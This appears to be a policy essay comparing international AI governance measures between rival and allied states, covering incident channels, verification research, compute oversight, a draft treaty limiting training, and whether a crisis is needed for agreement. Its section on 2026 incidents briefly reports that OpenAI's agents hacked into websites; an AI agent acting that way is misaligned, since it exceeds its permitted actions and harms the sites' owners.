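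The research is also separate from the inspections it supports, so two states can design an inspection device together without admitting anyone to a real data centre. In a Cold War precedent for such joint work, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, which helped the two governments settle how to check a limit on the size of such tests.

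### Why testing divides the two assessments

Dennis and colleagues put model evaluations in the strong group, while Bucknall and colleagues put them in the harder group. Both ratings can be right. If countries test models differently, a dangerous model may pass in the country with the weaker test and then spread. But a joint test of whether a model can break into computer systems would show each country what the other's models can do and how its experts test for it.

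The test for accepting a shared rule shows how a measure that suits allies can fail between rivals. The numbers below are invented and apply to each of two states.

| Measure | Divergence cost avoided | Adjustment cost | Verification cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cyberattack tests between allies | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Joint cyberattack tests between rivals | 8 | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Shared testing software between rivals | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

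The rivals do better with the smaller measure, even though it avoids less than half as much harm. States seem to behave similarly in practice. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, traces joint testing to a partnership between the American and British safety institutes in April 2024. The institutes promised to share test data and to attack models together to find their weaknesses. Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation with Britain that November, and Canada followed in June 2025.

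*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reached a compatible result by comparing groups of countries that could write standards. It considered like-minded states best suited to standards that depend on values and appetite for risk, including product tests and thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. For a group that included the United States and China, it suggested standards that build trust and set a minimum level of safety, such as plans for responding to incidents.

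In May 2026, scientists and officials met in Singapore to update a 2025 list of research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the updated version, the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei, Tsinghua University and a research academy under China's industry ministry. The document identifies "areas of mutual interest", research and information that competitors can share with little risk to themselves. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information.

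The scientists list certain verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, some risk evaluations and thresholds for unacceptable risk among the areas of mutual interest. The 2024 paper on safety institutes considered thresholds better suited to like-minded states, and the scientists may be too optimistic about them. Competitors can safely share a method for setting a threshold, but a government that accepts the threshold may later have to hold back its own best model. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul were never set.

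Agreement among these assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because Robert Trager and Anka Reuel helped write both frameworks and the Singapore document draws on Bucknall and colleagues for its idea of mutual interest. The Singapore meeting had much stronger Chinese participation, but participants spoke as experts and could not commit their governments.

### Ten measures compared

Neither framework covers every measure or rates how strongly a state would want to cheat. The table below therefore combines their ratings with judgements based on the theories, treaties and talks discussed above. The last column lists the scores taken from the frameworks. The rest are judgements, and a specialist could reasonably move many of them by one step.

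Where a cell has two scores, the first applies between rivals and the second among allies. A high divergence cost makes agreement easier, while high scores in the other three columns make it harder.

| Measure | Divergence cost | Adjustment cost | Temptation to cheat | Verification cost | Scores from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific reports | Medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
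| Incident channels | High | Low | Medium / low | Low | Divergence: Dennis and colleagues |
| Human control of nuclear launch | High | Low | Low | High | None |
| Verification research | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Adjustment: Bucknall and colleagues |
| Safety protocols | High | Low | Medium / low | Medium / low | Divergence: Dennis and colleagues; adjustment: Bucknall and colleagues |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | High | Medium | Medium / low | Medium / low | None |
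| Oversight of compute providers | High | Medium / low | High / low | Medium / low | Divergence: Dennis and colleagues |
| Joint evaluations | High | High / low | Medium / low | High / low | Divergence: Dennis and colleagues; adjustment between rivals: Bucknall and colleagues |
| Content and rights rules | Low | High / medium | Low | Low | Divergence: Dennis and colleagues |
| Limits on training | High | High / medium | High / medium | High / medium | None |

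Converting the experts' ratings into these scores required some interpretation. Dennis and colleagues used only two groups, so "high" here means strong benefits and "low" means lower or mixed benefits. Bucknall and colleagues ranked areas only as easier or harder, and considered just part of the adjustment cost.

The measures are ranked first by adjustment cost, and then by verification cost if states would be tempted to cheat. Human control of nuclear launch ranks near the top despite its high verification cost because no state wants to break that promise, so it needs little checking. Divergence cost is nearly the same for allies and rivals, because a stolen model can do as much damage in an allied country as in a hostile one. The other three columns differ between allies and rivals, except for three of the first four measures.

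### Measures that cost rivals little

Shared scientific reports come first because they require so little of states. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, based on experience with climate change, that a shared understanding of the facts is an important first step for countries with different interests and values. But the harm from failing to coordinate is only moderate, since separate national reports do no direct harm.

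A report that reviews AI research requires little change from states because it leaves policy to governments. A government could cheat by pressing the writers to soften a finding. Bucknall and colleagues regard political pressure as a real danger, but outsiders can read the same research and object. Governments may still object to the body that produces a report, as the United States did at the UN.

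Incident channels get a high score for divergence cost because Dennis and colleagues gave a strong rating to incident monitoring. Monitoring is broader than a telephone line, so the score goes slightly beyond their finding. Chatham House says that governments and international organisations can act faster in an emergency if they have agreed on procedures beforehand. The adjustment cost is low because each government decides what to say.

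That freedom also lets a government stay silent about an embarrassing accident, so the temptation to cheat is medium between rivals. The receiving state can easily check a warning against what it sees on its own networks, but it is hard to tell when a warning has been withheld. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a reporting template to help close gaps between the ways existing frameworks define, monitor and report incidents. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss accidents that companies keep to themselves.

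Nuclear powers could promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. No nuclear power would let a rival inspect its command software to check that it was keeping the promise, but neither side has much reason to break it. The divergence cost is high because one country's faulty system could destroy the other.

Verification research is worth little until states have an agreement to verify, so its divergence cost is medium. However, a state is unlikely to trust a verification device that its rival designed alone, and joint work from the start could prevent that problem. The dangers depend on what the device reveals. An inspector may learn trade secrets by asking which data went into a model, but would learn much less by checking only whether the developer trained it on a dataset the inspector already has. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what members could learn, letting them fly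 over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

States have little temptation to cheat in joint research because either side can walk away. A state might still hide a flaw in a shared design and exploit it years later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws, which should make this harder.

Safety protocols set out how developers should identify dangers, protect their models and respond when something goes wrong. Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from making these protocols international, and rivals already have similar material to work from. Western developers have published safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024. States can share a standard for securing model weights without revealing how any particular company does it, much as they share encryption standards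 but keep their own keys.

Some protocols, such as a shared definition of a serious incident, are close to a pure coordination problem. Others require a company to stop work when a model becomes too dangerous, and a government that fears falling behind may not want its companies to obey. Although the texts are public, checking compliance with the second kind would require access to the laboratory. The scores in the table are averages of the two kinds. States also compete over who writes the standards. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have used this as cover to impose standards that favour Chinese companies, but consider such misuse an exception.

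### Measures that cost some states much more than others

Every government wants to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and criminal gangs. Governments have a lot to lose if their policies diverge, because one careless release can undo everyone else's precautions. The participants in Singapore reported estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. They also stressed that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release and that users can often remove its safeguards.

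China's industry would bear most of the adjustment cost of a strict limit on open-weight models, although American companies that publish weights, such as Meta, would object too. Governments may be tempted to ignore criminals on their territory who attack only a rival's companies.

Foreign experts can download a published model and test it themselves, so checking it reveals no secrets of the country that made it. Verification gets a medium score because models that companies sell or lend privately are harder to check.

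Oversight of compute providers applies to companies that rent out chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) adapted an idea from banking, where banks must establish who their customers are. Under its proposal for the United States, providers would:

1. gather information on customers and look for signs of fraud
2. keep records
3. report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government.

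The proposal also calls for partner countries to adopt similar rules. ITU's *AI Governance Day* explains that cooperation makes providers and developers less likely to move to places with weaker oversight. The strong rating from Dennis and colleagues therefore fits this measure well.

Checks on rented chips can be fairly unintrusive. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell what type of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training, and how much computing it uses. Providers cannot see models that need so little compute that people can train them on ordinary hardware.

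Allies could share such reports fairly easily. Reports shared between rivals would show which companies and ministries were building what, and a government could quietly exempt its own laboratories or data centres. China has another reason to refuse, because a shared customer register would help the United States enforce its November restrictions on Chinese use of rented chips. The two countries could still run similar schemes separately and warn each other about criminals.

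Joint evaluations put secrets at greater risk. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Some tests only require asking a model questions, but a state could then cheat by submitting a weakened version or training its model to do well on the expected test. More access would reveal the cheating but also expose more secrets. The same trade-off has defeated many arms control proposals. The scores are lower among allies because companies already give friendly governments early access to their models.

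### Content and rights rules

This group covers limits on speech, protection of personal data, and measures against bias. Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits from international action on privacy and bias. They did not rate rules on political speech, but the same rating seems reasonable because such rules do little damage abroad. The group is unusual because states lose little by keeping different rules but would have to give up a lot to align them.

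The main obstacle is that governments want different rules. Cheating is a smaller problem because the rules are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that international coordination can make it harder for countries to adapt rules to their own culture, economy and institutions. The score is medium among allies because even the United States and the EU disagree about privacy and speech.

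A common rule can also be unnecessary when different measures achieve similar results. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) notes that the EU tries to reduce bias through legal compliance while ASEAN uses more flexible means, and if both work reasonably well, neither gains much by adopting the other's law.

Content provenance is an important exception. Dennis and colleagues rated its international benefits as strong, and governments can agree on how to mark an AI-generated video even if they disagree about whether people should be allowed to watch it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes using existing standards organisations to make authentication tools compatible, with shared databases for tracing content. A label marking AI-generated content would belong with safety protocols in the table. States might have more to lose from a shared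 database, since a government could use it to trace the author of a political video.

### Limits on training

The most detailed proposal for limiting AI training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably destroy humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The MIRI Technical Governance Team later explained how the coalition would deal with countries that did not join.

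The draft combines several kinds of control:

- Members would gather their AI chips into registered clusters on their own territory and let others verify how they used them.
- The treaty would limit the scale of training runs by setting thresholds in FLOP, the number of calculations that a run uses.
- Members would ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. Their citizens could not fund, teach or publish such research anywhere.
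- Inspectors could interview researchers and work inside selected organisations. Other members could demand an inspection within 24 hours if they had credible suspicions.
- A country that moved towards superintelligence, whether a member or not, would face sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.
- A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters and related assets, and would remain subject to these measures afterwards.

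In an emergency, the treaty's technical body could adjust the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days unless its council objected. A fixed threshold would become too loose as methods improved. Suppose that a threshold of 100 units is just low enough to prevent a dangerous capability today, and that researchers halve the compute needed for that capability every year. After three years, the threshold would have to be 12.5 units to prevent it. A government that signed would therefore be accepting lower thresholds in future without knowing how low they would become.

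Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and could not sell AI services to members. Cutting off the hardware is plausible because so few companies supply it. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips, and three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory those chips use. Members could use the coalition's supervised computers for beneficial work, and poorer members would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs.

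If MIRI is right about the danger, a single project in any country could kill everyone, so the divergence cost is as high as it could be. The other costs are just as extreme. The United States would have to stop its most valuable companies from developing better models, and China would have to open its data centres to the country that restricts its access to chips. Chatham House sees no incentive for Washington to bind its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. The ban on teaching and publishing would also conflict with academic freedom and, in the United States, probably with constitutional protection of speech, and a side payment might not settle these conflicts of value.

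As in the models of AI races, the temptation to cheat depends on how dangerous governments think it is to advance alone. The high score is based on the assumption that at least one major government would expect to control the superintelligence it built. The MIRI team expects that if one country rushed to build superintelligence and other countries doubted they could stop it, those countries might abandon the treaty and race too.

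The treaty also needs tools that states do not yet have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that several international proposals for controlling compute rely on technology that is not yet good enough for governance, including chips that measure their own use, cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, and checks that preserve privacy. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a tracker of governance initiatives that predates the UN panel's work, listed none that dealt with compliance. Until such tools exist, verification would depend more on inspectors, who could learn much more than whether a country was obeying the limit.

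Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. A training limit among allies would burden them less, because many have no frontier developers and they are less afraid of one another's inspectors. But if the limit left out either the United States or China, the two leading countries, the one left out could continue training beyond it, and the other would lose its lead without removing the danger.

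## Proposals for making costly measures acceptable

A state that would lose from a shared rule will sign only if something changes its costs. In the invented example of a checked reporting rule, state B would avoid a divergence cost of 6 but incur costs of 9 for adjustment and 2 for verification, a net loss of 5. State A would gain only 4, too little to cover B's loss. Researchers have proposed several ways to close such a gap, though some sceptics think only a crisis will close it.

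| Proposal | What would make B accept | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Staying outside costs B more than 5 in lost trade | States outside, and members that stop trading with them |
| Benefit sharing | B receives benefits worth more than 5 | The states that provide them |
| Conditional treaty | B has to obey only when the danger is great enough to justify the cost | Developers of the most capable models |
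| Cheaper verification | Free checks would cut B's loss only to 3, so B would still need a payment | Governments and companies that develop and install the equipment |
| Crisis | B's estimate of the divergence cost rises from 6 to more than 11 | The victims |

### Closing markets to states that stay outside

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states. It would deal only with civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems that a state builds under its own authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. The scheme has four steps:

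1. The organisation sets minimum standards together with national regulators and companies. In one version, states would have to license the training of models above 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. A state that lacks the staff can ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
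3. The organisation audits the state's laws and its ability to enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell chips and models to those states.

Civil aviation already works much like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot punish states, but the US regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country falls short, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the agency's standards. The US and China are rivals, but both use access to their markets to support the same minimum rules.

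Certification would raise the cost of staying outside an agreement, as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol did. That cost depends on how much of world AI trade the members control. Suppose that joining costs state B 5, and staying outside costs it 1 for every 10% of trade that the other members control. B joins if they control more than half. If they control 60% and a member with 20% leaves, the cost to B of being outside falls from 6 to 4, so B leaves too.

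Trager and colleagues see a danger of such a cascade in the stronger version of their scheme, in which a state must restrict trade with outsiders to keep its own certificate. The advantage of that version is that a state could not leave enforcement to others without losing its own market access. Trager and colleagues cite a study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but trade agreements may also succeed because states expect to profit from them directly.

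B would still be 5 worse off than if the scheme had never existed. It would sign only because refusing had become worse, so it would have reason to cheat or to look for other trading partners.

One objection to the scheme is that officials who write standards may learn secrets about how the best models work. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators, rather than foreign inspectors, would examine the leading companies. This reduces the secrets that verification exposes, but writing some standards still requires knowledge of the most advanced models. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. The organisation should then lower its compute thresholds, but it can do so only if the company's government reveals that the discovery exists. Governments could brief a few trusted officials, as they do with intelligence about nuclear sites, though Trager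 and colleagues concede that this would probably not fully solve the problem.

A more serious difficulty is that the leading states have the least to fear from exclusion. The great powers largely wanted the same rules for aviation and nuclear power, but Trager and colleagues admit that the interests of these states diverge on AI. Their paper suggests reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries and starting with a smaller group. But if the United States stayed out, the group's members would have to give up American models that many of their own companies use. Limiting market access could help spread a rule that the United States and China had already accepted, but it would be unlikely to force either of them to accept one.

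### Paying reluctant states in access, chips or knowledge

In benefit sharing, states that lead in AI give others access to models, compute or technology in return for accepting a rule. The economic case for it is that a benefit can be worth more to the state that receives it than it costs the state that provides it. Suppose a rule gains state A 4 and costs state B 5. A cannot cover B's loss in cash out of its own gain. But if A gives B access to a model that costs A 2 to run and is worth 6 to B, A ends with a net gain of 2 and B with a net gain of 1.

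*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes benefit sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for joining an agreement. It adds that leading states may like benefit sharing because it enlarges their share of the world market. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* reports that China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The paper's Chinese and foreign contributors complain that export controls leave less room for cooperation.

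The usual worry is that the benefits strengthen a rival. If B's access also cost A 3 in lost advantage, A would end up with −1 and would not offer it. How serious this is depends on what A provides:

| Benefit | Cost to the provider | Can the provider withdraw it? | Help to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Low | Yes, immediately | Limited, although a rival can learn from the model's answers |
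| Time on supervised computers | Moderate | Yes | Depends on the work that the provider permits |
| Chips | High, because each chip can serve only one owner | No, once delivered | Large |
| Model weights and research | Low, because copying is cheap | No | Large and lasting |

The first two benefits look safer for the provider, which can withhold them if the other state breaks the rule. But this leaves the recipient dependent, which many states without frontier developers already fear. Chips and knowledge would give these states more independence, but the provider would lose its leverage over them. Stafford and Trager's idea of sharing only older discoveries is one compromise.

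States could also spy through an organisation set up to share benefits. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. Leicht expects the great powers to be suspicious whatever the design, because any proposal from a middle power may look like an attempt to catch up. A provider could keep the sharing body separate from the one that audits frontier developers, but this would not remove the suspicion.

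Benefit sharing is most useful for recruiting states that want AI services and have little frontier industry to restrain. It is least useful between the United States and China. Advanced chips are an obvious thing to offer China in return for accepting a limit, but they are what Washington is most determined to withhold.

### Duties that wait for danger

A state may accept a burden that it would bear only in an emergency. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI becomes so dangerous that the reporting rule would save B 18, and a 75% chance that the rule would save it only 2. The average is 6, as before, and a permanent rule still leaves B 5 worse off. If companies have to report only in the dangerous case, B expects to gain 0.25 × (18 − 9) = 2.25 before paying for checks. The checks cost 2 because they have to run all the time to detect when the danger arrives. B still has an expected gain of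 0.25, so it accepts the rule.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend uses two such conditions, a compute threshold that triggers audits and a finding of unacceptable risk that triggers a pause:

1. National AI safety institutes set the compute threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. When a model exceeds it, the institutes or other public bodies test the model during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors examine the developer's security and management.
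3. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the state must make the developer pause.
4. Cloud companies report how much compute their customers use. Governments also track chip sales and look for unreported data centres, and an international body might carry out inspections.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China to join. Developers would pay for the audits and lose time and income during a pause, while their governments would risk losing a lead in AI.

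Agreeing on the compute threshold is already difficult. Scholefield and colleagues collected proposals from the campaign group PauseAI, the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and Tolga Bilge, who drafted a treaty. The figures below compare these proposals with earlier laws and GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train.

| Proposal or law | Threshold | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
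| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1/20,000 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 1/200 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1/20 |
| PauseAI, EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 1/2 |
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | 5 times |

The thresholds in the proposals for international agreements differ by a factor of 10,000, but all are low enough to cover a model from 2023. Audits would therefore begin as soon as the treaty took effect. For frontier developers, the only condition left to be met would be the second, a finding of unacceptable risk.

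That finding would be even harder to agree on. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. Righetti wants governments to design tests whose results would persuade the public that a pause was justified. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers show that a model is safe. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be, development would continue under Righetti's approach and stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

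A government with a leading company would have strong reason to dispute an unfavourable finding. Scholefield and colleagues rely on the institutes' expertise to settle such disputes, but they note that China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work. Different views of the danger can also stop a state from signing. If B put the chance of the dangerous case at 20% instead of 25%, it would expect to gain only 1.8 from the conditional duty but spend 2 on checks.

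States that disagree could start with a framework convention, in which they first accept general aims and later add protocols with specific duties. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this approach for AI, and advise listing the protocols at the start and setting dates for negotiating them. Otherwise, states could sign the general part and postpone the rest indefinitely.

### Cheaper checks and the secrets they expose

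All these proposals need some way to check what states and companies do. The methods that already work best reveal the least about what a computer is doing. Scholefield and colleagues ranked four groups, drawing on work by Akash Wasil and co-authors:

| Method, from most to least feasible | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and financial records | Who bought chips and related equipment | Smuggled or home-made chips may not appear |
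| Satellites, infrared images and energy use | Where large data centres are | They do not show what the chips are computing |
| Inspections | What is in a building, and possibly what it is used for | Inspectors may see unrelated secrets |
| Devices in chips and data centres | Where chips are and what kind of work they do | They need more research and may require new or altered chips |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Some checks would work with existing hardware. Verifying rules on training and using AI in data centres would need more equipment, which could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They expect severe political obstacles to verification for mobile devices in sensitive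 areas, such as weapons.

Under one proposal, data centres would install hardware built only for verification, and the parties would create a data centre that all of them had checked and could trust. That data centre would run calculations that keep the underlying information private. For instance, it might compare a company's records with a treaty limit and report only whether they were consistent, so neither government would have to give the other its companies' records.

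Governments, chip makers and data centre owners would have to spend the money well before knowing whether a treaty would follow. The investment could still change what states could negotiate. Gan notes that if monitoring became cheaper during a pause, this could offset the shrinking time available to respond to a breach. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still judged much of the necessary technology inadequate in 2026.

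Better equipment may also fail to reassure governments. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US–China agreement that would not limit AI but would require each country to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint office monitor it. To confirm the size of a run, the office might need to know how many chips a data centre had, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. The same facts could show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and which sites served its armed forces. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

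Daley adds that AI makes the trade-off worse. An analyst with a good AI system could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power use to work out a laboratory's schedule. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn from the stored data in ten years' time. He describes a cycle:

1. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see.
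2. The monitors become less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks make spying easier, which increases the original fear.

The third step is political, because scientists cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of tremors that might have been secret explosions. Suppose there were 20 such tremors in a year and one was a test. Three random inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have 35%. Seismologists could not say which chance was high enough. Later that year, the two countries signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

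To slow the cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability, which means that they separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information and let the inspected state check what has left the building. Researchers have reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow tasks, but no one knows whether the method would work against a hostile government. Daley also proposes that experts from both sides test equipment before their governments take negotiating positions. Scientists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a pace he considers much too slow for AI.

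The cycle is plausible, but it need not prevent every agreement. The INF Treaty's negotiators broke a similar cycle by using a less revealing sensor. Daley and Harack and colleagues are also answering different questions, since engineers may build a workable system in a few years and then find that neither government will let the other install it.

### The case that no design will work

Leicht thinks such proposals start from a mistake. He says many advocates treat international AI governance as a coordination problem, by which he means that some arrangement would satisfy every important state if experts could find it. In his view, no such arrangement exists at present. The checked reporting rule illustrates his point because it leaves A and B worse off in total, and no division of that loss can satisfy both.

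He first argues that the United States does not need a treaty to regulate AI and has no regulatory standard it wants others to adopt. It might want concessions on military bases or manufacturing, but hardly anything on AI. It has also become unwilling to make even small concessions to allies for their support. A Chinese proposal would fail without American backing, and countries that joined it might lose access to American chips and models. The middle powers know less about AI than the two states they hope to restrain and have little to bargain with.

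Leicht also doubts that governments understand what they would be negotiating. An American export plan from the end of the Biden presidency divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips, with India in the second tier and the EU split between two. Leicht thinks governments would have fought much harder over their places if they had grasped the importance of AI. Their muted response is some evidence that they hadn't, although some may have objected privately or expected the next administration to drop the plan.

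Even a well-designed agreement could become obsolete during negotiations. The EU AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. As AI became more prominent, ministers and heads of government took over the negotiations, saw the Act as economic and security policy, and reopened compromises their officials had reached. An AI treaty would face the same problem if negotiations began with deepfakes and ended with military advantage.

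Leicht therefore expects governments to react to particular harms with narrow deals, probably in hurried meetings of national leaders. His model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won support from the United States, China and Russia, but later collapsed. He wants experts to write short, modular proposals now, so that leaders have something usable when they suddenly need it.

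The critique is strongest against limits on training, since no state has yet offered to accept the losses they would bring. It is weaker against less demanding measures such as common reporting formats, where states do face a coordination problem. It also assumes that incentives are fairly fixed, but several of these proposals aim to change them. Less burdensome checks, and benefits that the giver can easily provide, can turn a joint loss into a joint gain. Leicht's best answer is that someone must first want to pay for them, and he doubts that Washington does.

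### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument behind Chatham House's view that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. It considers binding agreement close to impossible under present conditions because Washington and Beijing are rivals, governments lack trusted ways to settle disputes about the facts, and public authorities are weak. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026 alone.

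Besides making inaction look more expensive, a crisis lets leaders bypass officials and interest groups that normally block decisions, though only until attention moves elsewhere. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three cases:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies together. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act quickly. Governments afterwards adopted stricter capital rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.
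- The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible.
- COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The later Pandemic Agreement leaves important guidance missing or non-binding.

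They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms the major powers alike, suitable institutions already exist, governments accept the same facts, and someone has the authority to act. They therefore recommend preparing treaty texts with a fixed core and parts that negotiators can adapt, giving safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and setting up private channels between governments.

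The preparation looks sensible even if the theory behind it is wrong. One of their examples, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the gases known as HFCs, had been ready for years when governments agreed on it in 2016, and their account mentions no disaster that made the agreement possible. Three cases are also too few to establish four conditions, especially when the conditions come from those cases. The two sceptical works do not provide wholly independent support either, since Wilkinson and colleagues cite another of Leicht's essays.

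Drafting a treaty in advance for governments to adopt after a crisis works only if the crisis is bad enough to move them but mild enough to leave them able to act. If the first serious loss of control were irreversible, the treaty would be useless. A smaller crisis could also make rivalry worse. If an AI system disabled a power grid and two rival governments blamed each other, both might develop AI faster.

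### The incidents of 2026

The US and China agreed on an incident channel in the same year that OpenAI admitted its agents had hacked into websites. The incidents may have made a channel more urgent without causing the talks, since the two governments had already decided in May to resume talks on AI. The timing therefore supports the crisis thesis less than it seems to.

The table applies the four conditions. The first two columns follow Wilkinson and colleagues, and the last is a judgement from the public record.

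| Condition | Financial crisis | COVID-19 | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The major powers suffer alike | Yes | Widespread harm, but governments blamed one another | No, the known harm fell on particular websites |
| Institutions are ready | Yes | Weak | The network of safety institutes excludes China, and the US–China channel was unfinished |
| Governments accept the same facts | Largely | No | Partly, because OpenAI admitted its agents' role |
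| Someone has authority to act | Yes | Mostly separate national responses | Unclear, because the United States has no specific federal reporting law and several Chinese agencies share oversight |
| International result | New rules and a new board | A weak agreement | A dialogue and an unfinished channel |

The incidents met none of the conditions fully, so the lack of a binding agreement is not evidence against the thesis. The little that followed is also weak evidence for the thesis, since an incident channel is one of the least demanding measures and states might have agreed to it without the incidents. Neither government accepted a burdensome limit, and Washington tightened its chip controls again in November.

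The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests what a severe AI incident might achieve. After coming close to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed the 1963 test ban treaty. The treaty was binding, but it covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. A ban on underground tests failed because the two governments could not agree on inspections, even though both had seen the danger only months earlier. A crisis can make inaction look more dangerous without making inspections less intrusive, so a severe AI incident might produce a binding agreement only on matters that states could already verify.

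Three outcomes would count against the crisis thesis. The clearest would be a costly, binding agreement between the United States and China in a calm period, for example because verification had become cheap. Another would be a severe incident that met all four conditions but produced no agreement within a year or two. The third would be a serious incident that harmed both countries and led them to race faster. Defenders of the thesis could always say that a crisis had been too small or had missed a condition, so the test is fair only if they judge whether the crisis met the conditions before they know the diplomatic outcome.
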